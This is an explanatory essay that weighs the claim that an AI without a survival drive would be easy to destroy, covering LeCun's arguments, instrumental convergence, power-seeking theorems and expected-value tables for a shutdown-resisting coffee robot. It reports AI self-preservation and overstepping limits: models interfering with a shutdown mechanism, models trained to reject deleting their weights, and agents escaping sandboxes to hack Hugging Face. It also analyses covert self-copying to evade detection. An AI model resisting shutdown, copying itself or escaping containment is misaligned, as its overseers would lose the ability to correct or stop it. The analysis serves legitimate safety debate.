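# Would an AI without a self-protective drive be easy to destroy?

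## The claim and its three parts

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain of interest. Researchers have argued for years about whether people could stop or destroy one if it became dangerous. The debate is partly about engineering, including where the machines are, what they run on and who can disconnect them. It is also about motivation, because a system is harder to stop if it resists.

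One reassuring view holds that a superintelligent system would not protect itself unless someone built in a drive to do so, and that its size and physical needs would make it easy to destroy. A well-known source for both claims is the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In 2019, when he was Facebook's chief AI scientist, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. In the online exchange that followed, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun added that a machine's "size and needs make it vulnerable to physical attacks".

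The claim combines three questions that need different evidence and may well have different answers. The first, about motive, is whether a system without a self-protective drive also lacks self-protective behaviour. The second, about exposure, is whether a system that does nothing to protect itself is easy to destroy. The third, about means, is whether a system that tried to defend itself could do so physically, which would require some control over buildings, machinery, supplies or people.

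Ordinary cases show that motive and ability don't always go together. A bank's ledger has no motives, yet it is hard to destroy because the bank keeps copies in several buildings in case one burns down. A prisoner has every motive to escape but very little means. So even if someone established whether a superintelligence would want to survive, they would still have to show whether anyone could destroy it.

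### Drives, goals and behaviour

The question of motive depends on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent here is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on some goal. It pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the deliberately odd example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Its instrumental goals might include getting a camera, a boat and a supply of power, and staying in operation until it finishes the count.

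A self-protective drive is a built-in disposition or final goal to preserve oneself. Self-protective behaviour is any action that makes a system harder to stop or destroy, whatever the reason for it. If the sand-counter copied itself to a second computer so that a power cut could not spoil the count, that would be self-protective behaviour without a self-protective drive. The claim relies on inferring that a system without the drive will also lack the behaviour, and that inference needs its own argument. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) introduced the name "instrumental convergence" for the thesis that this inference generally fails, because agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as survival.

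Writers on this question use the word "drive" in different senses. LeCun and Zador mean something like an instinct, hardwired into an animal's nervous system. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote two early papers on the subject, used "basic drives" for tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, so a designer doesn't have to build them in. Bostrom disliked the term because it suggests a felt psychological urge. He noted that nobody would say a typical person has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, though most people have good instrumental reasons to file one. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an AI would have a survival drive while expecting the same behaviour from it.

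### What an AI consists of

Exposure and means depend on what there is to attack or defend. Nobody knows how a superintelligence would be built or how much hardware it would need, so we have to rely on current systems for a physical picture. Their core is a neural network, a program made up of many simple connected units. Stored numbers called weights set the strength of each connection, and training is the process that finds those numbers. The initial stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts.

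Training a model produces a file. A model with 120 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 240 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A model a hundred times larger would fit on a few hard disks.

The file does nothing until someone loads it onto chips, which then compute an output for each input. Each running copy of the model is called an instance. Large models run in data centres, which are big collections of networked servers. These depend on electricity, cooling, a network that connects them to users and to each other, and staff who replace failed parts and keep everything else running. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters and web access. To make a model act as an agent, developers surround it with software that gives it a memory, a browser and other tools.

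LeCun's phrase about "size and needs" fits the data centre well but hardly fits the weights. The chips are bulky, conspicuous and power-intensive, and nobody can copy them like a file. The weights are enormously expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. An attacker who wants to destroy an AI therefore faces two different targets, and destroying one does not guarantee the destruction of the other.

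"The AI" also does not correspond neatly to any one of these parts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, reports that no single piece of hardware maps neatly onto one conversation. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that an agent with a coherent set of goals may include more than its weights, such as shared memory, context or a group of subagents. On that account, wiping an agent's accumulated memory might destroy that agent even if a perfect copy of the weights survives.

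### Four things "destroy" can mean

People who say an AI would be easy to destroy can mean any of four outcomes, which differ mostly in how easy they are to undo.

| Outcome | What has to happen | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one instance | One running copy ends | Someone starts another from the same weights |
| Taking a service offline | Every instance behind the service ends, or loses its power or network | The operator repairs the machines or moves to others |
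| Erasing every copy | Every stored file of the weights disappears, including backups, downloads and stolen copies | A single overlooked copy, plus machines able to run it |
| Preventing a rebuild | Nobody trains an equivalent model again | Enough chips, money, data and know-how in any one place |

Stopping one instance and taking a service offline are forms of shutdown, which leaves a restart possible. Destruction in the strict sense means removing every copy of a system or every means of running one. If a superintelligence needed hardware that existed in only a few places, for example, an attacker could destroy that hardware without deleting any copies, and no one could run them until someone replaced it.

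R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is easy to stop on one machine but much harder to erase entirely. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights. A person who runs R1 on rented machines can stop that instance in seconds by ending the program, and DeepSeek can close its own chat service whenever it likes. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can also take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier to casual users. But they find no way to roll back all existing copies once the weights are public, because people have stored them locally or hosted them again elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks from released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". R1 has done nothing to cause this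 difficulty, which arises because other people hold copies.

Unlike R1, the most capable models have mostly been closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights private. If the developer of a closed model really holds every copy, it can decide alone to erase them all. But the weights could be stolen without the developer's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. R1 therefore shows that erasure can be practically impossible, but not whether it would be for a superintelligence that never left its developer's servers.

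Preventing a rebuild is harder still, because the target is no longer a particular file. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which limits the number of possible builders. But Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap held, an open-weight model comparable to the erased one would appear within about a year. Developers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which some researchers have done with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot surpass the best existing models, and it needs a capable model to start from, but outputs saved before the erasure would presumably work as well as new ones.

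An AI's motives can also depend on which of these outcomes it counts as its ending. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, leaving preferences, intentions and value judgments out of the training text. Models that had learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete every copy of those weights. Models that had learned to identify with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject a proposal to end it. Weights-identified models agreed to be shut down, have their parameters deleted and hand their work to a substitute in 74% of cases when the substitute was an identical deployment elsewhere, and in 18% when it was an unrelated one. The models were trained for the purpose and chose among labelled options in written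 scenarios, so the results are weak evidence about what an AI would do with real power over its own fate. But they make it plausible that an agent could be indifferent to losing an instance and still resist the loss of its last copy, or the other way round.

### Motive and location

Whether the claim holds for a system depends mostly on whether the system has any motive to protect itself, built in or derived, and whether its weights and machines are at one site or many.

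| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **No motive** | The claim fits: nothing resists, and one loss can be final | Nothing resists, but no single loss is final |
| **Motive** | The system resists, and the outcome depends on its means | The system resists, and no single loss is final |

The claim that an AI without a self-protective drive would be easy to destroy holds only if the AI runs at a single site. Even then, the site must hold the only copies of the weights or the only machines that can run them. If there were a forgotten backup in another city, destroying the site would cause a long outage, but the system could eventually be restored.

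The bank ledger and R1 are examples of a system that has no motive to protect itself but exists at many sites. The claim would be right that such a system is indifferent, but wrong about how easy it is to destroy. Owners have their own reasons for dispersal, which means keeping copies or machines in many places so that no single loss destroys the system. Dispersal protects an indifferent system as well as any other.

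If an AI has a self-protective motive but runs at only one site, the first half of the claim is wrong, but the second may still be right. LeCun's remark about physical attacks fits this case best, since he offered them as a fallback in case the safeguards in a machine's objectives failed. How well that fallback works depends on what the machine can do before anyone acts, including whether it can leave the site. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already criticized people who propose to "switch them off" in Scientific American in 2016, on the grounds that a superintelligent machine would think of that too.

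People worry most about a system with a motive and many sites. Both halves of the claim fail for it, unless the sites share some dependency that an attacker could remove. An agent that can copy its own weights to other machines can move itself from the left column of the table to the right, and a one-site system with a motive might try to do so.

There are three positions on motive. LeCun and Zador hold that an AI protects itself only if someone builds that drive in, and the title of the essay *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026) shows that this view still has defenders. Russell, Bostrom and others hold the convergence thesis, that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to stay in operation. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) that an agent never given the goal of surviving "will derive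 this goal". The third position is that the answer depends on the agent's goals and how its designers built it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to investigate whether the convergence thesis is true.

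## The view that machines have no survival drive and are easy to destroy

### The argument from evolution

In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Under this definition, the goal has to come from something other than intelligence. In animals, natural selection wired the goal of survival into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. Machines did not evolve this way, so LeCun and Zador conclude that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled" and that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

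LeCun and Zador also suggest why so many people assume the opposite. Humans descend from often violent primates, among whom cleverness helped in the struggle for rank, so a clever thing that doesn't want to be in charge seems odd to us. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't give it the urge to. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males, who compete for mates, fight often. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador think fighting and seeking dominance have more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

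The psychologist Steven Pinker likewise denies that any law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and gives women as a counterexample. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science at Ghent University, quotes Pinker and agrees with him in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, a Human Progress essay that Boudry also posted on his own site in March 2026. In a footnote, however, Boudry concedes that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their life goals.

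That footnote points to a weakness in all the animal examples, which concern dominance rather than survival. An orangutan with no interest in rank still climbs away from a tiger. Every animal we know of evolved by natural selection, so no animal can show us what intelligence looks like without a survival instinct. The evolutionary argument does establish that machines lack one source of self-protective behaviour, but its conclusion follows only if there are no other sources, and there are at least three candidates.

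A machine without a survival drive could still come to protect itself by reasoning from a goal, which is the convergence thesis. It could also do so by imitation. Large language models learn from text that evolved creatures wrote, and Boudry grants that they can therefore behave in ways that work just like human deception, whether or not they have any motives. Presumably they can also pick up human ways of talking about death and acting in response to it.

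The last possible source of a survival drive is natural selection among machines. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) wrote that whether to be terrified of a superhuman computer depends crucially on whether it evolved through natural selection. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks believes that the race between AI companies already amounts to natural selection. Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich reply that it looks more like the domestication of animals, because human designers decide which systems get to "reproduce" and favour friendly and obedient ones. But they agree that AIs which "go feral" and evolve blindly could become very dangerous, and Boudry thinks self-replicating AI should probably be banned. This is a large exception, because an AI that copies itself without permission is also the kind that would be hardest to destroy.

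### LeCun's five points

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and the argument that followed is the fullest defence of the view by its supporters. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, commenter Elliot Olds objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from making money. Russell made the same point with a small calculation about a coffee-fetching robot. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five replies.

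He began by arguing that any such motive is temporary: "Once the robot has brought you coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears." This does limit the problem when tasks are short. But he also grants that the robot has something like a self-preservation instinct until the coffee arrives, although nobody built one in. And many tasks have no natural end, such as running a power grid or, for Olds's stock trader, making as much money as possible.

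In the discussion beneath his Human Progress essay, Boudry gave the starker example of an intelligent drone whose only instruction is to find its target and blow itself up, and asked where its instinct for self-preservation was. A reader answered that the drone "*is* self-preserving, until it isn't", because it can't explode before it reaches the target. Boudry replied that it merely executes a strategy and wouldn't care if someone overruled the instruction and switched it off. I think the two are describing different things, at least if the drone can plan. Such a drone would have no self-protective drive, but it would have a reason to dodge enemy fire. Whether it would also have a reason to ignore a recall order depends on what its designers wrote into its objective.

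LeCun next discussed that objective, the numerical score that a system works to maximise. He said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, such as a heavy penalty for hurting anyone, and compared it to building cars without brakes. He said one would also have to be "rather incompetent" to have no way of adding terms when the machine did something unforeseen. Societies already correct children through education, and adults and companies through law. LeCun expected machines to be easier to correct, because people can change a machine's objective directly.

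Russell responded on safeguards that people build machines with the wrong objectives "all the time". The usual method in AI assumes a fixed, known objective, so engineers pick something they can measure, such as clicks on a social media feed. Another participant, Richard Mallah, added that an objective would need too many caveats to write them all in, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to sell a system before it is safe enough.

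LeCun and Russell drew different lessons about correction from Facebook's example. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this "makes my point for me", because the company had given the wrong objective to a platform that was not especially smart but reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun considered it unremarkable that bad side effects emerge and people fix them.

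Facebook, a competent company, deployed a bad objective on an enormous scale, which counts against LeCun's view of safeguards, but it also replaced that objective, which supports his view of correction. However, the software that ranked posts could not anticipate or prevent the change. A capable agent might treat a new objective, like shutdown, as something that would stop it from achieving its current one. In his confidence about correction, LeCun is therefore assuming that the machine would not resist, which is the point in dispute.

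Russell's other example is closer to a system that resists control. He described fossil-fuel companies as maximising a fixed objective, profit, and said they foresaw global warming five decades ago and campaigned successfully against attempts to restrain them. LeCun accepted that attempts to correct corporations and governments sometimes fail, and called this a much more immediate existential threat than AI.

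By the end, LeCun proposed as common ground that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. They still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. In Bengio's summary, LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability (an illustrative figure) of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. Bengio also worried that one careless or greedy person could release a dangerous AI even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one.

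### Physical attack and the virus analogy

The claim that a superintelligence would be easy to destroy rests on LeCun's fourth point. He wrote that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs expose it to physical attack. He also argued that the attacker need not be clever: "A virus is infinitely less intelligent than you, but it can still kill you."

The virus analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence makes a system invulnerable. Intelligence doesn't stop a virus from entering your cells, and it wouldn't keep a computer running without electricity. But the analogy only shows that a less intelligent attacker can win, whereas "easy to destroy" means that it usually would. Most people recover from most viral infections. Their immune systems protect them without any thought, and human intelligence has added vaccines, quarantine and clean water,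 and has eradicated smallpox, which had killed people for centuries.

People attacking a superintelligence would also have few of a virus's advantages. Viruses copy themselves in vast numbers, mutate, and have had a very long time to adapt to their hosts, so an infection can spread even if almost every individual virus fails. A self-copying AI has more in common with a virus than its human attackers do. The attackers might get only a few attempts, against an opponent unlike any they had faced before.

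A person has one body and no backup, so a single infection can kill them, but it leaves the rest of humanity alive. The analogy therefore suits an AI that exists in one place but is of little use for one with copies elsewhere. It also doesn't help with the engineering question of how much damage would put a data centre out of action.

LeCun's fifth point was that a second machine, designed solely to neutralise the first, would "win every time" if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Chess gives this some support. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in *Daedalus*, he observes that a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess. But chess has fixed rules and both players start with equal forces, so it is weak evidence about a conflict whose outcome depends on the time, place and methods, which one side may choose.

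People would also have to trust the second machine. Zador had suggested "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robots, and Russell called the proposal "frankly terrifying". Bengio took him to mean that the defenders would carry weapons and could have bad objectives of their own. LeCun replied that the defenders would be more like police than soldiers, with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

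LeCun's list of "escalating solutions" is appealing partly because each measure backs up the others, but their failures would probably be related. If safeguards, correction, physical attack and a specialised opponent each failed independently one time in ten, all four would fail together only once in 10,000. But a system that could hide a flaw in its objective from its designers could delay the correction and use the extra time to prepare for a physical attack on it.

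### Weak subgoals and the threat of retaliation

LeCun also argued in the 2019 exchange that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". Otherwise, he asked, why don't solitary animals such as orangutans try to dominate others? If dominance were useful for almost any goal, an intelligent ape should seek it even without an evolved instinct.

The orangutan is again evidence about dominance, and a solitary animal may have little to gain from dominance. People often let an instrumental goal override a hardwired one, as when a patient agrees to painful surgery to live longer or walk again. LeCun's own account of law depends on this. He says punishment creates subgoals such as "don't steal", and those subgoals have to be strong enough to hold back evolved desires.

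His claim is more useful as a design proposal. If engineers could hardwire the safeguards and leave survival as a subgoal, they could try to make the safeguards take priority whenever the two conflicted. Their success would depend on the weights they gave to each and on whether training produced the intended objective, not on any general weakness of instrumental goals.

Zador disputed a different step, the idea that killing people would be a robot's best way to protect itself. He argued that people might retaliate against a robot that wasn't omnipotent, and that an omnipotent one would have endless alternatives, such as "an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch". He compared choosing to kill people to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not the natural answer.

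This is a fair objection to stories in which a machine's first move is to wipe out humanity. It doesn't show that a machine would leave its off switch alone, and Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. The threat of retaliation also deters only an agent that has some reason to avoid being destroyed, so it wouldn't deter machines that were indifferent to their own destruction.

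### The view in 2025 and 2026

Boudry has given the most developed recent version of this view. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that people use "goal" for two different things: the drives of evolved creatures, which hold in every context and come with a sense of self, and the narrow targets of programmed systems, which depend on the situation. In the Human Progress essay, he gives the example of a chess engine, which never resists being switched off just before checkmate, even though "you can't checkmate if you're unplugged".

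A simpler explanation for why a chess engine doesn't resist being unplugged is that its model of the world contains only a board and pieces, and its only possible actions are chess moves. It can't represent the plug or act to protect it. An agent with a browser, a memory and access to the machines it runs on doesn't have that limitation, so the chess engine is weak evidence of how such an agent would behave.

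In addition to narrowness, Boudry wants designers to make every goal conditional, so that a system pursues it only while running and always subject to further instructions. He also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the system's reward to zero, but that may not prevent resistance. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and someone comes to switch it off before it delivers. It gets 0 if it complies or if someone notices it resisting. If there is a one in ten chance that nobody notices and the coffee arrives, resisting earns 0.1 points on average, so a robot that maximised its expected score would resist. A one-point penalty for getting caught would change the average to −0.8, and the robot would comply.

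In a comment on the Human Progress essay, one of Boudry's readers raised the deeper problem that training may not give a system the objective its designers specified. If it doesn't, even a well-chosen penalty might not work as intended.

Another reader challenged Boudry's statement that today's language models "remain completely indifferent" to shutdown, citing experiments by Palisade Research in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Boudry replied that the same models complied when the wording changed, so the resistance was role-play and not a stable drive. The reader agreed that there was no stable drive, but said that resisting in some contexts was enough to make "completely indifferent" false. The reader also argued that if we say a model "cares" about finishing a task, we should say that a model that blocks a shutdown to finish "cares" in the same sense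 about not being stopped.

The reader's argument is stronger here, because how easy a machine is to destroy depends on how it behaves. A person trying to stop a machine faces the same obstacle whether it is playing a role or pursuing a goal. Boudry's point about context still matters for how persistently the machine would resist. He then conceded that a system able to take over the world against human opposition would need long-term planning, stable dispositions and self-preservation, and would have goals in a substantive sense. But he denies that these come automatically with greater intelligence. A third reader agreed with him on that and thought the real disagreement was over how motivated people would be to build such systems.

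LeCun's conclusion has not changed since 2019, though his emphasis has. In the original exchange he said that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that nobody had a good design for one. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports him telling an audience in Paris that language models are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that progress would be too gradual for an overpowering system to appear suddenly (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026). He expects machines to match humans in every domain eventually, but told Manyika that "we will still be their boss".

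The evidence about safeguards has changed the most. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents "totally preventable" and says many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

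He may be right on every count, and the incident alone isn't evidence of a survival drive. But in 2019 he thought only the unbelievably stupid would leave out the safeguards. If a leading developer can fail at containment as badly as he says, the assumption that builders will take sensible precautions looks much weaker, and Russell and Mallah were right to question it.

LeCun supports open models, but his point about "size and needs" hardly applies to a model that, like R1, anyone can download. According to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), he accused Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models. LeCun doesn't believe these models threaten anyone's survival, so he has little reason to care whether people could destroy them.

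## The view that having a goal gives a reason to survive

The two sides agree on more than the tone of the 2019 exchange suggests. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which is close to what LeCun and Zador mean when they call intelligence and survival decoupled. He also accepts that an artificial mind need not care about injury, food or staying alive for their own sake, but he still expects capable machines to protect themselves.

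### The argument step by step

Omohundro (2008) began with a chess-playing robot because nobody expects one to do harm. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, even though nobody had programmed it to. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued more briefly that a robot that aims to play good chess should try to stay on because it plays none while it is off.

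Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. An agent has a goal that reaches some way into the future.
2. In the agent's model of the world, the goal will probably go less well if someone stops the agent.
3. The agent can do something that makes a stop less likely, and doing it costs the goal less than it gains.

An agent by definition chooses actions by their expected effect on its goal, so it will protect itself when doing so serves that goal. This argument does not depend on a survival drive or on evolution.

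The argument's premises exclude systems such as Boudry's chess engine, which can neither represent its plug nor protect it. Omohundro was thinking of a much more powerful machine that can predict how its actions will affect the world beyond the board.

Omohundro also needed a reason to expect powerful systems to behave like agents. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in 2008, takes one from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off. Economists have proved that an agent can avoid being exploited through preferences like these only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some consistent measure of how good each outcome is. Omohundro argues that competitors find and exploit inconsistencies in both markets and nature, and that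 a machine able to redesign itself would remove its own before anyone found them.

Bostrom is more cautious about this step. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of resolving them. The theorem therefore describes a possibly weak pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Commercial pressure is probably stronger, since companies want to sell systems that can finish long tasks without supervision.

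In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro expects a system to protect itself with physical hardening, redundant storage with error detection, and defences against intruders. Because damage is usually local, he also expects it to spread its information and its copies over different places. Data centres already take most of these measures, and banks protect their ledgers in similar ways. An agent that took them all would be hard to destroy.

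If the chess robot believed that a roboticist would keep trying to unplug it, it would even have a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in a goal that counts only chess games would weigh against murder. Omohundro doesn't think this is inevitable. He wants designers to build in cooperative goals, and he wants laws and enforcement to restrain machines as they restrain human sociopaths.

The same reasoning applies to correcting an AI, which LeCun relies on. Omohundro says the chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom regards this motive to keep one's goal unchanged as in a sense more fundamental than survival. A software agent can move between machines and copy itself exactly, so losing one copy need not matter to it as long as something with the same goal carries on.

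Omohundro allows an exception for a system that expects to lose everything, which might accept a change that preserved part of its goal. An operator who could credibly threaten to erase every copy of the system would therefore have some bargaining power, while one who could stop only a single instance would have very little.

Bostrom words his claim modestly, saying that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions". From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* tests this inference. The strength of an agent's reason to survive matters, because an agent could care about its survival to some degree and still let someone shut it down.

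### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell's example in the 2019 exchange was a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that because "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead", the best solution necessarily includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference.

Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is a 0.1 chance that someone switches it off before the coffee arrives. If it doesn't resist, its expected score is 0.9. If it resists, the attempt fails with probability *f* and the robot scores 0. Otherwise the coffee is certain to arrive. Its expected score from resisting is therefore 1 − *f*, which is more than 0.9 only when *f* is below 0.1. In Russell's button example, *f* is zero and pressing the button has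 no downside, so any risk of shutdown makes it worth pressing.

If only one delivery is at stake, resisting shutdown improves a robot's chance of making it whenever the attempt is less likely to fail than the shutdown is to happen. A robot that sees someone already reaching for the plug has almost nothing to lose by resisting, so even a poor attempt is worth making. People who want a machine to comply would therefore do better to keep it from learning that a shutdown is certain, which may be hard if the machine is more perceptive than they are.

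Suppose the robot instead has 20 deliveries to make, with the same risk before each one and no restart. If it always complies, it makes 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰ deliveries on average, or about 7.9. If a single act of resistance at the start can remove the risk for good, resisting gives an average of 20 × (1 − *f*). Resisting is better whenever *f* is below about 0.6, so the robot would resist even when resistance is somewhat more likely to fail than to succeed.

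| Deliveries to make | Expected deliveries if it complies | Resisting pays when *f* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 7.9 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 0.99 |

A robot that complies can expect to make at most nine deliveries, however long its list, because someone will almost certainly have switched it off by then. Only a robot that resists being switched off can expect to make more.

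LeCun's point that the self-preservation instinct disappears once the coffee arrives fits the top row of the table, where the robot has nothing left to gain by staying on after a single delivery. Bostrom's counterexample is an agent that must make exactly 32 paperclips and then keeps checking its count, because each check makes success slightly more certain and it has no other goal. Similarly, if the coffee robot thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that it had left the cup in the wrong room, it would have at most 0.001 to gain by staying on to look. An objective that subtracted 0.002 for touching the off switch would cancel this small motive. LeCun is therefore right in practice about short tasks, provided the objective includes such a penalty.

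Zador's point about retaliation affects *f*, because resistance is more likely to fail if people would respond by destroying the robot. A robot with one delivery to make should not resist if the chance of failure is above one in ten, but a robot with 100 deliveries should still resist even when that chance is nine in ten. Retaliation is also a weaker deterrent for a more capable robot, because it works only if people notice the resistance, and such a robot can choose the method they are least likely to notice, such as secretly copying itself.

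Ability also affects how large the penalties that Boudry proposes must be. A one-point penalty was enough for a robot that people would catch nine times in ten. If they would catch it only one time in ten, it would score 0.8 on average with that penalty by resisting a shutdown that was otherwise certain. The penalty would have to be more than nine points to deter it.

These results assume that the robot stays off once it is switched off. If staff turned it on again after every interruption, it would lose only one delivery per shutdown. Complying would then yield 18 deliveries out of 20, and resisting would be better only when *f* was below 0.1, as with a single cup. A replacement makes even more difference. If a second robot would finish the job 95% of the time, a one-cup order would be delivered 99.5% of the time when the first robot complied with shutdown, so it should resist only if its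 chance of failure were below 0.5%. A machine with the same goal can therefore have very little reason to resist a shutdown but a strong reason to resist destruction.

Omohundro expects copies of a system to keep protecting themselves even when others could replace them, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of any other system's. An operator could weaken that motive by giving the robot good evidence that its replacement was reliable, but this would only help if the operator wanted the robot's goal carried out. An operator who switches off a robot because its goal is dangerous will not offer it a replacement with the same goal.

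### What Turner and colleagues proved

The convergence thesis is about almost all goals, so an example of one robot can't establish it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that the worry comes entirely from treating machines like people, and they set out to show that it can arise without that mistake.

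The argument uses a standard model in AI called a Markov decision process. It has a finite number of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can end up permanently in shutdown or in one of three rooms. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, so only the reward where it ends up matters. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four places as rewards in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest number in six of these, and in the other 18 the optimal agent avoids shutdown. Each assignment that favours shutdown can be turned into three that don't by swapping shutdown's reward with that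 of each room in turn.

This argument doesn't depend on what the rewards represent. The more places an agent can end up, the smaller the share of reward functions that favour shutdown. An optimal robot might pass through any particular room on its way somewhere else, but it can't go anywhere after shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to run into a ghost can carry on and reach a single "game over" state, or turn round and keep thousands of other possibilities open. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

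Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from a given state. Dead agents have little power because they have only one option. The researchers conclude that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The condition "if physically possible" matters for the claim that a superintelligence would be easy to destroy, because the theorem is about what an agent would do with the options it has and doesn't show that resisting is one of them.

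"Most" in the theorem means most ways of rearranging the rewards, with each rearrangement counted once. Engineers don't choose objectives at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some than others. The six distributions that favour shutdown in the example are valid reward functions, and a designer who wanted an agent to accept shutdown could choose one of them. The result is therefore compatible with LeCun's reply that people choose the objective. But designers can't assume an objective is safe just because it doesn't mention survival, since most such objectives favour survival in these environments.

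The result also covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Real systems are rarely optimal and never see everything. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they haven't proved it. The shutdown result assumes an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the present. If an agent cares only about its next step and its rewards are drawn at random, it has no tendency to prefer the path with more options later. The table for the coffee example shows the same pattern, since the motive to survive is weak for short tasks and strong for long ones.

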